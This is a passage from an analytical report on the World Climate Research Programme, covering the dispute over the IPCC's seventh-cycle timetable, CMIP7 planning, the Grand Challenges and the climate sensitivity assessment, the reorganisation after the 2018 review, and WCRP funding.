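| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |

All four proposed schedules put the physical science report in April or May 2028, so climate modellers already know roughly when their deadline will be. The dispute matters more to researchers who study impacts and mitigation. Publishing the impacts report in April 2029 instead of July 2028 would give them nine more months to use the new climate simulations.

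India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya have been the most prominent supporters of a slower schedule. They argue that scientists and officials in poorer countries need more time to take part. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, said that the faster timetable leaves developing countries too little time to do research, publish it and comment on drafts. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group, India asked at an earlier meeting, "Who will produce literature?", and said that authors from developing countries take a long time to get papers published. Saudi Arabia objects to overlapping reviews and to a schedule driven by "the political priorities of a select group". Russia sees minimal risk of losing authors or publishing outdated research.

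Dozens of other countries, including EU members and small island states, want all the reports in 2028. The Netherlands said later reports would be much less relevant to policy. The Least Developed Countries, a negotiating group of the world's poorest states, called delay a "betrayal" of vulnerable countries, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time*. Asianet Newsable reports that Zambia thought the IPCC could meet the 2028 date and still include developing countries if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave those countries more support. The IPCC's co-chairs defend the overlaps, which let experts see drafts of different reports side by side.

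Each side also disputes whether the faster schedule is unusually short. Luxembourg compared an earlier version of it with the fifth cycle and said it was not rushed. Measured from the formal start of each cycle, Carbon Brief's dates give a less comfortable answer:

| Cycle | Start to physical science report | Start to mitigation report | Agreed timetable to physical science report |
|---|---|---|---|
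| Fourth | 58 months | 61 months | 39 months |
| Fifth | 65 months | 72 months | 47 months |
| Sixth | 70 months | 78 months | 47 months |
| Seventh, all reports by September 2028 | 58 months | 62 months | 14 months, if governments agree in March 2027 |
| Seventh, last report in July 2029 | 58 months | 72 months | 14 months, if governments agree in March 2027 |

The faster option takes ten months less to reach the mitigation report than the fifth cycle did, and the slowest option takes exactly as long as the fifth cycle. The IPCC worked at a similar pace in the fourth cycle, but it had far fewer papers to read. Saint Kitts and Nevis pointed out that the seventh cycle has fewer special reports than the sixth.

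Some observers think the slower camp's main aim is to weaken pressure to cut emissions. Kari De Pryck, who lectures at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the concerns about inclusion are legitimate. Both points seem right. The poorest countries want the reports early, which makes it harder to justify delay on their behalf. However, governments and scientists from the same country can want different dates. A government may need evidence for negotiations while a scientist needs another year to publish. Raman Sukumar, an Indian ecologist and vice-chair of the group writing the impacts report, wants that report before COP33, although his government prefers 2029. More time would help scientists in poorer countries only if they had money for research.

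Meeting the 2028 date would not guarantee that governments used the reports. The stocktake began collecting information in November 2026, and its technical phase ends in June 2028. Even under the faster option, the impacts and mitigation reports would arrive only in time for the final, political phase. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, thinks this is rather late and expects some governments to complain that they had too little time to read such long reports.

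### The December budget deal

The timetable dispute nearly stopped the IPCC's work because each year's cost depends on which meetings take place. India and several other countries did not want to discuss the budget until governments had settled the work plan. In early November, the new reports' authors warned about money and timing in an open letter (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*).

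Governments met again online from 1 December and agreed on a 2027 budget early on 4 December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they deferred the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. A French diplomatic source told AFP that the countries favouring delay had first tried to pass a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work. They gave up after China sided with the majority, according to Boursorama's *Climat : un budget pour le Giec mais toujours pas d'accord*. Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* reports that in November China had still supported Kenya's request for more time and resources.

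Skea found the agreement encouraging. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called the IPCC's press release "misleading", because work would continue only under very difficult conditions. Governments had put off funding for some meetings needed for the main reports, according to UA.News' *Кліматична група ООН відклала фінансування ключових зустрічей*. The budget is about 10 million Swiss francs, but annual contributions have fallen to 3.5 million. The United States, once the largest contributor, left the IPCC in January 2026. Unless other countries pay more, most of the approved spending will have to come from reserves.

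The deferral probably helps the governments that favor the slower schedule. Skea had said in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, because the competing schedules have different meetings and reviews in 2027. Governments missed that deadline. They could still choose the faster schedule in Singapore, but each meeting that authors have to postpone makes that schedule less realistic.

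### How CMIP7 is preparing

Modelling centres could not wait for governments to agree, so in September 2023, two months after the cycle began, a CMIP task team proposed a list of experiments for the optional Assessment Fast Track. It consulted modelling centres and the wider community twice, and the WCRP's working group on coupled models endorsed the final list in March 2024. The list includes future scenarios, tests of how models respond to greenhouse gases, and experiments that separate human from natural causes of climate change. Groups that produce regional projections or model ice sheets or the impacts of warming also use the results, and they can begin much of their work only when the global results are ready.

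CMIP has a working schedule for the Fast Track but says it cannot finalize that schedule until the IPCC approves dates for the physical science report. Specialist projects outside the Fast Track can ignore those dates.

Centres had started the first CMIP7 simulations by the JSC's session in April 2026, 25 months before the likely approval of the physical science report. At about the same point in the sixth cycle, scientists could already download 2 petabytes of results.

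The JSC heard that journals might take too long to review papers based on the new simulations. As a rough calculation, suppose governments approve the report in May 2028 and its authors need six months after the literature cut-off. If scientists need six months to analyse the model output and write a paper, and journals take six months to accept it, the output has to be available by November 2026. That gives modelling centres about seven months from April 2026 to produce it, or about four if journals take nine months.

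The JSC agreed to help CMIP's leaders issue a statement asking the wider community to recognise the problem. A statement costs nothing and may persuade some editors, but the WCRP has no authority over journals or the unpaid scientists who review for them. Faster reviews could also be less careful, at a time when few people know the new models well. A later cut-off would give researchers more time but leave the IPCC's authors less time to check the findings.

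Even if governments settle the dates in Singapore, the timing problem will return, because stocktakes happen every five years and IPCC reports have recently taken about seven. In 2017 governments considered a five-year IPCC cycle, a ten-year cycle with updates halfway through, and special reports for each stocktake. The group that studied these options finished in 2020 without recommending any. CMIP plans to update its projections every five years, which would give each stocktake new simulations, but governments might have to use them before the IPCC had assessed them. Hare worries that weaker research would then gain influence. De Pryck is less concerned, because governments already used many other sources in the first stocktake, including reports from UNEP and the International Energy Agency.

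## Whether the Grand Challenges of the 2010s changed what was studied

In the 2010s the WCRP tried to influence what climate scientists study by naming seven Grand Challenges. It spent very little on them and relied on volunteers and national grants for the work. Work on two of them has produced clear results: an assessment of climate sensitivity that the IPCC used, and a yearly global forecast. But scientists were working on both subjects before the WCRP named them, so it is hard to tell how much the Challenges changed what was studied.

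### How the JSC chose the topics

After the 2009 review told the WCRP to set clear priorities, the JSC looked for urgent topics that cut across the core projects. It collected ideas at a conference in 2011, which more than 1,900 people attended, and then announced six areas. The list changed later. Bony (2015), in *WCRP Grand Challenge on Clouds, Circulation and Climate Sensitivity*, listed five Challenges and two possible additions, on decadal prediction and biogeochemical feedbacks. By the time of the 2018 review there were seven:

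- Clouds, atmospheric circulation and climate sensitivity
- Prediction of the climate over the next few years
- Extreme weather
- Water for the world's main food-producing regions
- Sea-level rise in different regions and its effects on coasts
- The worldwide effects of melting ice
- The carbon cycle's response to warming

WCRP's *The Grand Challenges ended at the end of 2022* lists six criteria for a Challenge. It had to identify a specific barrier to progress, offer a good chance of significant progress within five to ten years, and allow measurable tests of performance. It also had to attract the best scientists as volunteers, capture the public's imagination and give the media a compelling story. Two of these criteria were about publicity, but none addressed whether national agencies would pay or what scientists should stop doing to make room.

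Slingo and colleagues found the process for choosing priorities among the Challenges unclear, and heard several definitions of a Grand Challenge. Each was supposed to have a limited life, but in 2017 the JSC was still discussing when they should end, and some were not due to start carrying out their plans until 2018 or 2019. All seven closed at the end of 2022, as the new Lighthouse Activities took over.

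### A budget for meetings

Stammer and Cleugh (2021), in *WCRP Income Strategy*, break down what the WCRP spent on coordination in 2019, apart from staff salaries and WMO's charges:

| Item | Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| Four core projects | 204,000 |
| Modelling, data and observations | 148,000 |
| JSC | 84,000 |
| WCRP's 40th anniversary | 79,000 |
| Secretariat operations | 52,000 |
| Seven Grand Challenges | 39,000 |
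| Other | 7,000 |

The anniversary cost twice as much as all the Challenges together. On average, a Challenge received about 5,600 francs and a core project received 51,000. WCRP's *Budget and Finance* includes a draft budget for 2021 that raised the total for the Challenges to 60,000 francs.

An average of 5,600 francs would hardly pay for a meeting. It would have come to 175 francs for each of the 32 people who attended one important workshop in 2015.

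### Four questions about clouds

Sandrine Bony, a French climate scientist, and Bjorn Stevens led the Challenge on clouds with ten colleagues. Bony and Stevens (2014) told the JSC that they had consulted other scientists and chosen four questions at a workshop at Ringberg Castle, Germany, in March 2014. *Clouds, circulation and climate sensitivity* (Bony, Stevens and colleagues, 2015) explains that the group chose questions that were central to understanding climate change and that recent advances had made easier to answer.

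| Question | Why it was hard |
|---|---|
| What role does convection play in cloud feedbacks? | Rising air mixes moisture out of the lowest layer over the ocean. In a warmer climate this should leave fewer low clouds to reflect sunlight, but models disagree about how strong the mixing is |
| What controls the storm tracks outside the tropics? | Warming weakens the temperature contrast between equator and pole near the surface but strengthens it higher up, and the two changes push the storms in opposite directions |
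| What controls the tropical rain belts? | Heating far from the tropics can move them. Models with too little cloud over the Southern Ocean produce too much rain south of the equator |
| What role does the clustering of storm clouds play in climate? | Climate models represent this clustering poorly or leave it out |

The Challenge then had to find funding. In April 2015 Bony, Stevens and colleagues (2015) reported to the JSC that one joint proposal, for €9 million over five years, had failed and that another, for €15 million over three years, was under review. The failed proposal would have provided €1.8 million a year, more than 40 times what the WCRP spent on all seven Challenges in 2019. The proposal under review was for the second phase of a project on high-resolution modelling, so part of the Challenge's programme was work that had already begun.

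They asked the JSC to explain to funders why basic science needs coordination, adding, "If you don't say this, who will?" They also wanted it to organise a new field campaign in the tropical Atlantic, a "GATE-II".

### The climate sensitivity assessment

In March 2015 the Challenge held another workshop at Ringberg, where 32 scientists spent five days on climate sensitivity. At the time, the IPCC put its likely range at 1.5–4.5°C, the same range an American committee had proposed in 1979. The participants thought they could narrow it by asking what would have to be true for the sensitivity to be below 2°C or above 4°C. They recommended a formal assessment under the WCRP.

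Twenty-five scientists published it in July 2020: Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. The calculation starts from a simple relationship:

sensitivity = energy trapped by doubling carbon dioxide / extra energy the planet loses per degree of warming

Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre. If the planet loses another 1.3 watts for each degree it warms, it stops warming after about 3.1°C. Scientists know the 4 watts fairly well, so most of the uncertainty about the warming comes from the energy lost per degree. Sherwood and colleagues estimated that loss in three ways.

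**Processes.** They added up the effects of separate feedbacks, such as changes in water vapour, clouds and ice, using observations and detailed models.

Researchers used the historical record to compare the warming since the nineteenth century with the energy that gases and particles had trapped or reflected. Nobody knows exactly how much warming the particles have offset. The pattern of warming also matters, because parts of the tropical Pacific have warmed less than models predict. If those parts catch up, low cloud cover there will probably shrink and the planet will warm more than the record so far suggests.

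The evidence from ancient climates came from the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, when the world was 3–7°C colder than in preindustrial times, and from a period about 3 million years ago, when it was 1–5°C warmer.

A simplified calculation shows the benefit of combining evidence. It weights each estimate according to its likely error, as data assimilation weights a buoy measurement against a forecast, and keeps the trapped energy fixed at 4 watts.

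| Evidence | Energy lost per degree (watts per square metre) | Sensitivity | Range, about two chances in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | 1.30 ± 0.44 | 3.1°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Historical record | 1.07 ± 0.55 | 3.7°C | 2.5–7.7°C |
| Both | 1.21 ± 0.34 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.6°C |

The historical record raises the lower end of the sensitivity range but barely changes the upper end, which evidence from the ice age constrains more. A sensitivity of 6°C would require an ice age 7°C colder than the recent past, which is at the limit of the estimates, and ice sheets with less than half the cooling effect that most studies find.

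Their full calculation has a two-thirds range of 2.6–3.9°C. They then repeated it without some of the evidence, or with a different starting assumption:

| Calculation | Two-thirds range |
|---|---|
| All evidence | 2.6–3.9°C |
| Without processes | 2.4–4.1°C |
| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7°C |
| Without ancient climates | 2.6–4.6°C |
| All sensitivities equally likely at the start | 2.8–4.5°C |

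Sherwood and colleagues also give a wider range, 2.3–4.5°C, to cover the alternatives they considered plausible. Those alternatives did not include discarding all the evidence from ancient climates. Even the wider range excludes much of the lower part of the old range.

The result depends on the three kinds of evidence being largely independent, because an error that affects two of them would count twice. The assessment found one serious candidate for such an error, the warming pattern in the Pacific, which influences both the process and the historical estimates. Allowing for it widened the 90% range for climate sensitivity from those two kinds of evidence only slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. The assessment could not test for errors that nobody has thought of.

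A year later the IPCC chose a likely range of 2.5–4°C, slightly wider than the assessment's main result and narrower than its cautious one. The IPCC also gave its own ranges for separate lines of evidence, so it did not simply copy the assessment. But *A comprehensive explainer of climate sensitivity to CO2* (Karlsen 2023) reports that Nic Lewis, a critic of the assessment, called it "extremely influential" and counted more than twenty citations of it in the relevant IPCC chapter. The narrower range also gave the IPCC a reason not to trust the hot models' rate of warming.

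The WCRP probably deserves credit for how this work was done. Scientists had studied climate sensitivity for decades, but few of them understood all three kinds of evidence, and the Challenge gave specialists a reason to spend five years combining that evidence. The work is weaker evidence that the WCRP changed what scientists studied. In an interview published by the WCRP, Stevens said that scientists had long concentrated on the average temperature and been slow to study changes in circulation. Three of the Challenge's four questions dealt mainly with circulation or the organisation of storms, yet its best-known result is a better estimate of how much the average temperature will rise.

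### From hindcasts to a yearly forecast

Near-term prediction covers roughly the next one to ten years. Over that time, natural variations in the ocean can matter as much as the warming trend, so the forecast has to start from the ocean's present state. Scientists test their methods with hindcasts, which are forecasts of years already past:

1. They set a model to the conditions observed at the end of, say, 1990.
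2. They run it forward for several years without adding any later observations.
3. They repeat this from many other starting years and compare the results with what happened.
4. They correct for drift, because a model gradually returns to its own average climate. If the third year of the hindcasts is on average 0.2°C too warm, they subtract 0.2°C from the third year of a new forecast.
5. They run the model again with the same greenhouse gases but without the observed starting conditions. The difference in accuracy shows how much those observations helped.

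Decadal prediction was also being studied before it became a Grand Challenge. Modellers had already made ten-year hindcasts for CMIP5 by October 2015, when Bony still listed the topic as a possible Challenge.

The newer development is the Global Annual to Decadal Climate Update, a public forecast that the UK's Met Office produces and WMO issues every year. Down To Earth reports that the 2026 edition combines work from 13 institutes, including centres in Barcelona, Canada and Germany. WCRP's list of the Challenge's members includes Doug Smith of the Met Office and Francisco Doblas-Reyes of the Barcelona centre. The Challenge may well have helped turn their research into a service, but they and their employers had their own reasons to do so.

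The 2026 edition predicts that each year from 2026 to 2030 will be 1.3–1.9°C warmer than the average for 1850–1900. WMO's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (2026) gives an 86% chance that at least one of those years will break the record set in 2024, and a 91% chance that at least one will exceed 1.5°C.

These forecasts will probably prove right, but anyone who knew the warming trend and expected a strong El Niño could have made similar ones. Predicting rainfall is a harder test. UN News (2026) reports that the update forecasts more rain than usual in parts of the Sahel and northern Europe, and drier conditions in the Amazon. Those are also the predictions farmers and water managers could use, if hindcasts show they are reliable.

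This handover was easier than that of the Pacific moorings. The forecasting centres already had computers, staff and models, so WMO mainly had to arrange for one of them to collect the results each year.

### Water for food-producing regions

Slingo and colleagues named the clouds Challenge among those performing well and praised its energetic leaders. They did not name the Challenges that were struggling. The Challenge on water for food-producing regions seems to have achieved less than the work on clouds or near-term prediction, and several of the panel's general criticisms could explain why.

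The Grand Challenge on water was supposed to cut across the WCRP, but GEWEX's *WCRP's Grand Challenges* shows that GEWEX led both this Challenge and the one on extremes. GEWEX had studied the water cycle since 1990. A scientist who already worked with GEWEX would have gained a new label for the same work, and perhaps another committee to sit on, but little new money.

Funders had the same difficulty. The panel thought an agency could easily see the value of paying GEWEX for a global dataset, as NASA did, but might not know how to support a Grand Challenge. The panel also suggested that the Challenges had made the WCRP more complicated, and that this might have contributed to a fall in the money it raised from national research organisations.

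The topic was also less precise. Its official title, "Water for the Food Baskets of the World", describes a need rather than the specific barrier that the WCRP's criteria called for. Whether a region has enough water for its crops depends on irrigation, groundwater and what farmers plant, as well as rain. Climate scientists can study rain, but they need experts from other fields, with other funders, to study the rest. The panel still included the subject among its examples for a new set of time-limited projects.

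### Did the Challenges redirect research?

The WCRP's Grand Challenges redirected research if they moved people or money from one subject to another, rather than just putting a label on projects scientists would have done anyway. A Challenge could succeed in either case, so good results do not show whether it changed what was studied.

Stammer and Cleugh, then the JSC's chair and vice chair, write that national agencies often launch calls for research "in consultation with the WCRP leadership". Such consultation would be a direct way to redirect money, but they name no calls, and they were arguing for the WCRP's funding. The 2018 panel also heard that funding agencies use the WCRP's advice when they set national priorities. Yet it found that these agencies no longer took part in the JSC's strategic discussions, which the US National Science Foundation had once attended often.

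The panel's findings on scientists are also mixed. Younger researchers found the Challenges exciting, and some may have changed subject as a result. The core projects, however, seemed content to follow their traditional agendas. Some of their members complained that the Challenges distracted from more fundamental work, which suggests that the Challenges were more than a label and took up some of their time.

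Better data could separate the two effects:

| Data | If the WCRP only named the work | If it redirected the work |
|---|---|---|
| National funding calls | A call cites a Challenge but continues an older programme with a similar budget | A new call cites a Challenge, and its money comes from another subject |
| Publications | Growth began earlier and continues at the same rate | Growth speeds up afterwards, and more than in similar subjects |
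| Researchers' earlier papers | The same people keep working on the subject | Many people arrive from other subjects |
| Grant applications | Scientists add the Challenge's name to existing plans | Scientists propose projects they had not planned before |

Publication counts could easily overstate the Challenge's effect. Suppose the annual number of papers on the clustering of storm clouds rose from 20 before the Challenge to 60 afterwards. If papers on similar subjects rose from 20 to 50 in the same period, the Challenge could explain only about 10 of the extra 40. Even those 10 might have another cause, because Bony and colleagues deliberately chose questions that had become easier to answer, and such questions attract researchers whether or not a committee recommends them.

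The ideas that the JSC collected in 2011 but did not choose would make a fairer comparison, because some must have looked almost as promising as those it chose. If the chosen subjects later gained more grants and more newcomers than the ones that were nearly chosen, the choice itself probably made a difference.

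## The reorganisation that followed the 2018 review

The WCRP closed its seven Grand Challenges in 2022 as part of a larger reorganisation. In 2018 an outside panel had advised the sponsors to replace all four core projects, write a new strategy and put a governing board above the JSC. The WCRP wrote the strategy, but it kept the four core projects and added two more. Its record since then is probably the best available test of whether a committee of volunteers can choose priorities and end work that other volunteers care about.

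### How the panel worked

The panel had seven members and worked from February to October 2017. It met in Paris in April, alongside the JSC's annual session, and in Geneva at the end of May. It interviewed the JSC, the secretariat, the sponsors, the leaders of all four core projects, and outside bodies such as the IPCC and the Met Office. The director, the core projects, the working groups and the Grand Challenges also assessed their own work in writing.

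Slingo and colleagues chose to interview people who knew the programme well, so they probably heard little from scientists who had left it or never seen a reason to join. Their account of the interviews mentions leaders of only one Grand Challenge and only one representative of the research funders. The interviewees criticised the programme a good deal, and because they were insiders, their criticism is more believable than their praise.

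### What the panel found

JSC members said they had no authority over the agenda of their own meetings. About 70 people had attended the latest one, so many that the core projects had to report in parallel sessions, and the reports left little time for strategy. The core projects set their own directions, and the JSC had little influence on whether these fitted together. A former director of the secretariat had told the JSC that the budget was his business, not the committee's, although the 1993 agreement says the JSC prepares it.

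The WCRP's last strategy had expired in 2015. The programme had added new groups to the old ones, and its core projects had begun to overlap. SPARC, the project on the stratosphere, planned to take the lead on atmospheric dynamics, which the review panel would have expected CLIVAR to cover. GEWEX, the WCRP's focal point for the land surface, was also studying storm clouds worldwide. A WCRP advisory council had counted 67 modelling projects, but only a small fraction of them aimed to improve the models.

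An earlier panel had noticed some of these problems. It concluded in 2009 that the WCRP "lacked the focus, planning and funding" to meet the challenges of climate change, and it made ten recommendations. Slingo and colleagues checked what had become of them, including these six:

| Recommendation in 2009 | Finding in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Set clear priorities | Priorities still unclear |
| Lead the development of Earth system modelling | A continuing strength, especially through CMIP |
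| Strengthen work on observations | A new data council, but possibly weaker links with GCOS |
| Involve more young scientists, women and people from developing countries | A good response |
| Find more money for coordination | Some early progress, but the secretariat's support was worse than in 2009 |
| Sponsors should meet regularly about the programme | No evidence that they did |

The WCRP responded well to the review's advice when it could add something, such as a council or support for a network of young scientists, but badly when someone had to give up an activity, money or the sponsors' time. A programme that responds to advice this way will keep growing more complicated, even if every addition is sensible.

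### What the panel proposed and what happened

Slingo and colleagues asked whether the WCRP still had the right core projects and answered with an "emphatic 'No'". They proposed three lasting "capability themes" instead. One would cover natural variations and prediction, another climate change and the feedbacks that strengthen or weaken it, and the third the processes behind both, such as storm clouds and melting ice. They avoided the term "core project" because it suggested something temporary. The WCRP kept the term but now defines core projects as perpetual.

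| Proposal in 2018 | Situation in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| A ten-year strategy and a five-year implementation plan | A strategy for 2019–2028 and, since 2025, a full implementation plan |
| Three capability themes to replace the core projects | All four core projects remain, one under a new name, alongside two new ones |
| A small set of projects lasting 5–10 years at most | Six Lighthouse Activities |
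| A governing board and a new agreement between the sponsors | No sign of a board, and the 1993 agreement still applies |
| A working group on model development | A new forum for discussing it |
| A JSC with fewer than 18 members | 16 members |
| More money for the secretariat | Lower contributions and the loss of a US grant |

The programme is a little simpler than it was. In 2018 it had 18 main bodies: four core projects, seven Grand Challenges, four working groups, two advisory councils and CORDEX, which coordinates regional climate projections. In April 2026, 15 activities reported to the JSC. However, some of the working groups had only moved down a level, into one of the new core projects.

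A governing board would have dealt with money and the sponsors, leaving the JSC free to concentrate on science. Without one, the JSC decided in April 2026 to set up its own fundraising team. The agenda for the open session (WCRP, 2026) also allotted about four of the nine hours to reports from the activities, a practice the panel had criticised. However, the JSC makes its decisions in separate closed sessions, where it may have had more time for strategy.

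The panel's formal recommendation on structure was milder than its opinion of the core projects. The panel asked the JSC to create a simpler structure suited to the new strategy, and listed the three themes among the points to consider. Manaenkova (2018) presented the advice to the JSC on the sponsors' behalf in *Co-sponsors' Review and Recommendations*, and summarised this recommendation without mentioning the core projects. The JSC could therefore keep the core projects without openly rejecting the recommendation.

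### The strategy for 2019–2028

A team of JSC members began writing the strategy in October 2017, as the panel was finishing its work. The sponsors approved it in 2019. Stan and Naish (2026), in *Beyond the Horizon*, list its four objectives:

1. Understand how the climate system works.
2. Predict how it will change in the near term.
3. Improve projections of its longer-term response, over decades to centuries.
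4. Connect climate science with what society needs to know.

The first three aims are close to the panel's three themes. The WCRP thus adopted the panel's division of the science as a list of aims, but did not reorganise its core projects to match. None of the core projects had to close, since a single one can contribute to several aims.

The objectives are also broad enough to include almost any climate research. The first objective in the draft that Rixen (2019) presented was "an integrated and fundamental understanding of the climate, its variations and its changes". Public consultation did little to narrow the plan. In a comment that WCRP published, one respondent acknowledged that the draft "already covers all aspects of social-natural climate research" and asked for more detail.

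The strategy left who would do the work to be decided later. WCRP's *39th Meeting of the Joint Scientific Committee* (2018) cites "practical reasons" for this, and the panel had also wanted the strategy to come before the structure. But a strategy that names no projects gives little help in deciding what to stop, though it is easy to agree on because it threatens nobody.

The JSC had expected to settle the implementation plan by 2020. It approved the new structure in mid-2021 and intended to have it fully working by late 2022, according to WCRP (2021). The first edition of the full plan appeared in 2025, with only three years of the strategy left. The pandemic presumably caused some of the delay.

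### The two new core projects

Earth System Modelling and Observations (ESMO) brings together most of the WCRP's modelling groups and adds one on observations. The panel had instead advised dividing the modelling groups among its three themes to integrate them fully with the rest of the science. One of ESMO's groups studies the errors that weather and climate models share, and another works on forecasts for the coming weeks and months. The new forum on model development also belongs to ESMO, although a discussion forum is a modest response to a problem the panel considered urgent.

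Regional Information for Society (RIfS) aims to turn climate research into information people can use in decisions, and it is particularly active in Africa. Its Global Extremes Platform is launching a yearly assessment of extreme weather with WMO.

In 2018 the panel found confusion about how CORDEX fitted in with the WCRP's other regional work and asked for clarification. Creating RIfS as a core project did not settle who was responsible for what, and eight years after the review it was still trying to formalise its relationship with CORDEX. WCRP also reports that RIfS asked the JSC for guidance because one of its co-chairs was absent.

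### The six Lighthouse Activities

Sparrow, who heads the secretariat, describes Lighthouse Activities as the new methods, technologies and institutions needed to give society reliable climate information. This description is looser than the rule for Grand Challenges, which had to identify a specific barrier to progress.

| Lighthouse Activity | Subject | Output or plan by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
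| Digital Earth | Kilometre-scale models, AI, and ways to combine models with data | A "hackathon" in 2025, in which about 700 people analysed kilometre-scale simulations |
| Explaining and Predicting Earth System Change | Causes of recent changes and prediction of the next ones | Evidence that estimates of ocean heat depend on where the measurements are, as well as how many there are |
| My Climate Risk | Climate risk, starting from the decisions that local people face | A network of regional hubs |
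| Safe Landing Climates | Dangerous climate changes and safe ways to avoid them | An assessment of tipping points, for submission to a journal in mid-2026 |
| Global Precipitation Experiment | Measurement and prediction of rain and snow | Coordinated "Years of Precipitation" in 2028–2030 |
| Research on Climate Intervention | Proposals to reflect sunlight or remove carbon dioxide | A series of webinars with one of the core projects |

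The tipping points assessment may prove the most useful of these. It reviews how well scientists understand abrupt or irreversible changes, such as the loss of an ice sheet. The WCRP is reusing a method that worked for the Grand Challenge assessment of climate sensitivity, whose leader, Steve Sherwood, co-chairs Safe Landing Climates.

Gettelman and Vidale (2026), who lead Digital Earth, write in *Update report for the WCRP Joint Scientific Committee* that they have plenty of good conversations with other parts of the WCRP, but that everyone is overstretched and the conversations often lead to little. They asked the JSC whether this meant "there is simply no interest" in some of their plans, or whether they had approached the wrong people. Digital Earth has no project office, which leaves more work for its two co-chairs.

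They attribute its successes partly to joining projects that already had funding, "where the community is going anyway". This is a sensible way for an activity with hardly any money to attract 700 people, but it also makes the hackathon weak evidence that the WCRP changed what scientists wanted to study.

### Why the old core projects survived

Closing a core project would have freed little money for the JSC to spend elsewhere, because national and regional agencies pay for the project offices. NASA and the European Space Agency, for example, have agreed to support GEWEX's office jointly. If GEWEX closed, the JSC could not transfer their money to a new theme, and would have to persuade both agencies to pay for something they knew less well.

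The best defence of the core projects is that a volunteer programme consists mainly of its communities. A company that closes a department can move the staff to another one, but if the JSC closes a project, it can only hope that the volunteers will join a new one. GEWEX alone runs about 40 projects through its four panels. Many of the people involved have presumably worked together for years and built trust that a new committee cannot create by announcing a theme. Slingo and colleagues accepted much of this argument. They found that core projects could mobilise scientists quickly, and warned the WCRP not to destroy "a community of engaged scientists".

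This is a good reason to keep people together, but a weaker one for keeping the same boundaries between them. Some people who spoke to the panel thought scientists would adapt if they could help design the new structure. The defence also applies to any group whose members have had time to become friends, even if its subject no longer matters much.

Core projects can change without closing, as SPARC has. The panel doubted that SPARC still had a distinct purpose and suggested moving its subjects to other parts of the programme. Instead, SPARC became APARC, which covers atmospheric processes more broadly and plans to do more work on the lower atmosphere. This may be healthy adaptation, but it is also close to what the panel called "mission creep", and APARC's own community benefited from the wider scope.

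The WCRP has found it much easier to end activities that were temporary from the start than core projects with no end date. Its tropical ocean programme and global ocean survey both finished, and the Grand Challenges closed together, so the JSC did not have to choose between them. To end a core project, the JSC has to decide that the work is no longer worth continuing and tell the people doing it.

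### Planning for 2029 and beyond

Stan and Naish, the JSC's vice chair and chair, propose eight research priorities for 2029–2039: interactions within the Earth system, the water cycle, AI, ice and snow, sea-level rise, extreme events, the carbon cycle, and regional risk. Five of these closely resemble former Grand Challenges. Their return is not in itself a failure, since the subjects are still important, but the list suggests that the WCRP renames priorities more readily than it drops them.

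At the April 2026 session, participants asked for the list to include more on the atmosphere and living things, while the International Science Council noted that it lacked climate communication and research on the global commons. WCRP's summary of the discussion records no request to remove a topic. Stan and Naish write that all the current research is relevant "but we will have to choose and elevate certain topics".

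They also want physical science, data science and benefits to society to become equal parts of the programme. Slingo and colleagues had advised the WCRP to concentrate on physical climate science and leave finished services to others, because they feared basic research would suffer. The JSC has not yet chosen between these directions. At the April session, some participants repeated the panel's warning.

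In April the JSC asked a task team to consider a systematic assessment of every Lighthouse Activity and core project, to identify achievements, gaps and overlaps. This was a cautious step, since the JSC had already asked a year earlier for a plan to review each core project every five years. The JSC wanted progress before a closed session in the last quarter of 2026, but no decisions from that session appear to be public yet. The team's final report is due at the next full JSC session, in 2027.

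Safe Landing Climates should be easy to close, because its leaders are looking for new ideas and would accept an end in 2027. My Climate Risk will be harder to close. Its members were disappointed to hear that it might close, since some of its hubs had only recently joined. Someone at the JSC's session suggested that RIfS could eventually take it over. That would preserve its contacts with social scientists and researchers in poorer countries, but it would add to the work of a core project that is still sorting out its responsibilities.

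## Who pays for coordination

In 2026 the JSC had to plan the WCRP's next decade after the programme lost the largest contribution it had expected, a grant from the United States. The WCRP planned to spend 564,000 Swiss francs on coordination that year, less than the European Space Agency had agreed to pay annually for the office of a single WCRP activity, CMIP.

### Four streams of money

| Stream | Who pays | What it pays for | Size |
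|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' payments | WMO and, to a small extent, the IOC | Mostly salaries in Geneva | About 1.3 million francs in 2020 |
| Voluntary national gifts | Academies, research councils and governments | Mostly meetings and travel | 152,000 francs from nine countries in 2021 |
| Project offices | Host countries and agencies | Staff for one activity | About 2.8 million francs in 2020 |
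| National research grants | National agencies | The research itself | More than US$4 billion for the science behind one IPCC cycle |

The International Science Council, the third sponsor, gives no money directly, but many of its member academies do. WCRP lists eleven contributing countries, including Russia and China.

Project offices are the largest funding stream apart from research. Stammer and Cleugh report that Germany's aerospace centre paid for the office of the core project on the stratosphere, and that Chinese and Indian institutes helped pay for CLIVAR's. The new CMIP office was due to raise the total to about 3.7 million francs in 2021. Their text gives 3.6 million for 2020, but their table gives 2.8 million, so the higher figure probably belongs to 2021. A host can withdraw its money at short notice, as Tim Naish warned the JSC in 2025.

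These figures exclude the volunteers' time, which their employers pay for. Stammer and Cleugh count about 1,200 people in the WCRP's core activities. If each gave two weeks a year, that would be about 50 person-years of work annually. At 100,000 francs per person-year, it would be worth 5 million francs, about as much as the sponsors, national gifts and project offices together provided in 2020.

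### How the shared fund works

WMO holds the Joint Climate Research Fund, which combines payments from the sponsors with national donations. Outside auditors check the fund every year. In WCRP (1993), the sponsors agreed to give the JSC and its staff "a large measure of flexibility" in administration and finance.

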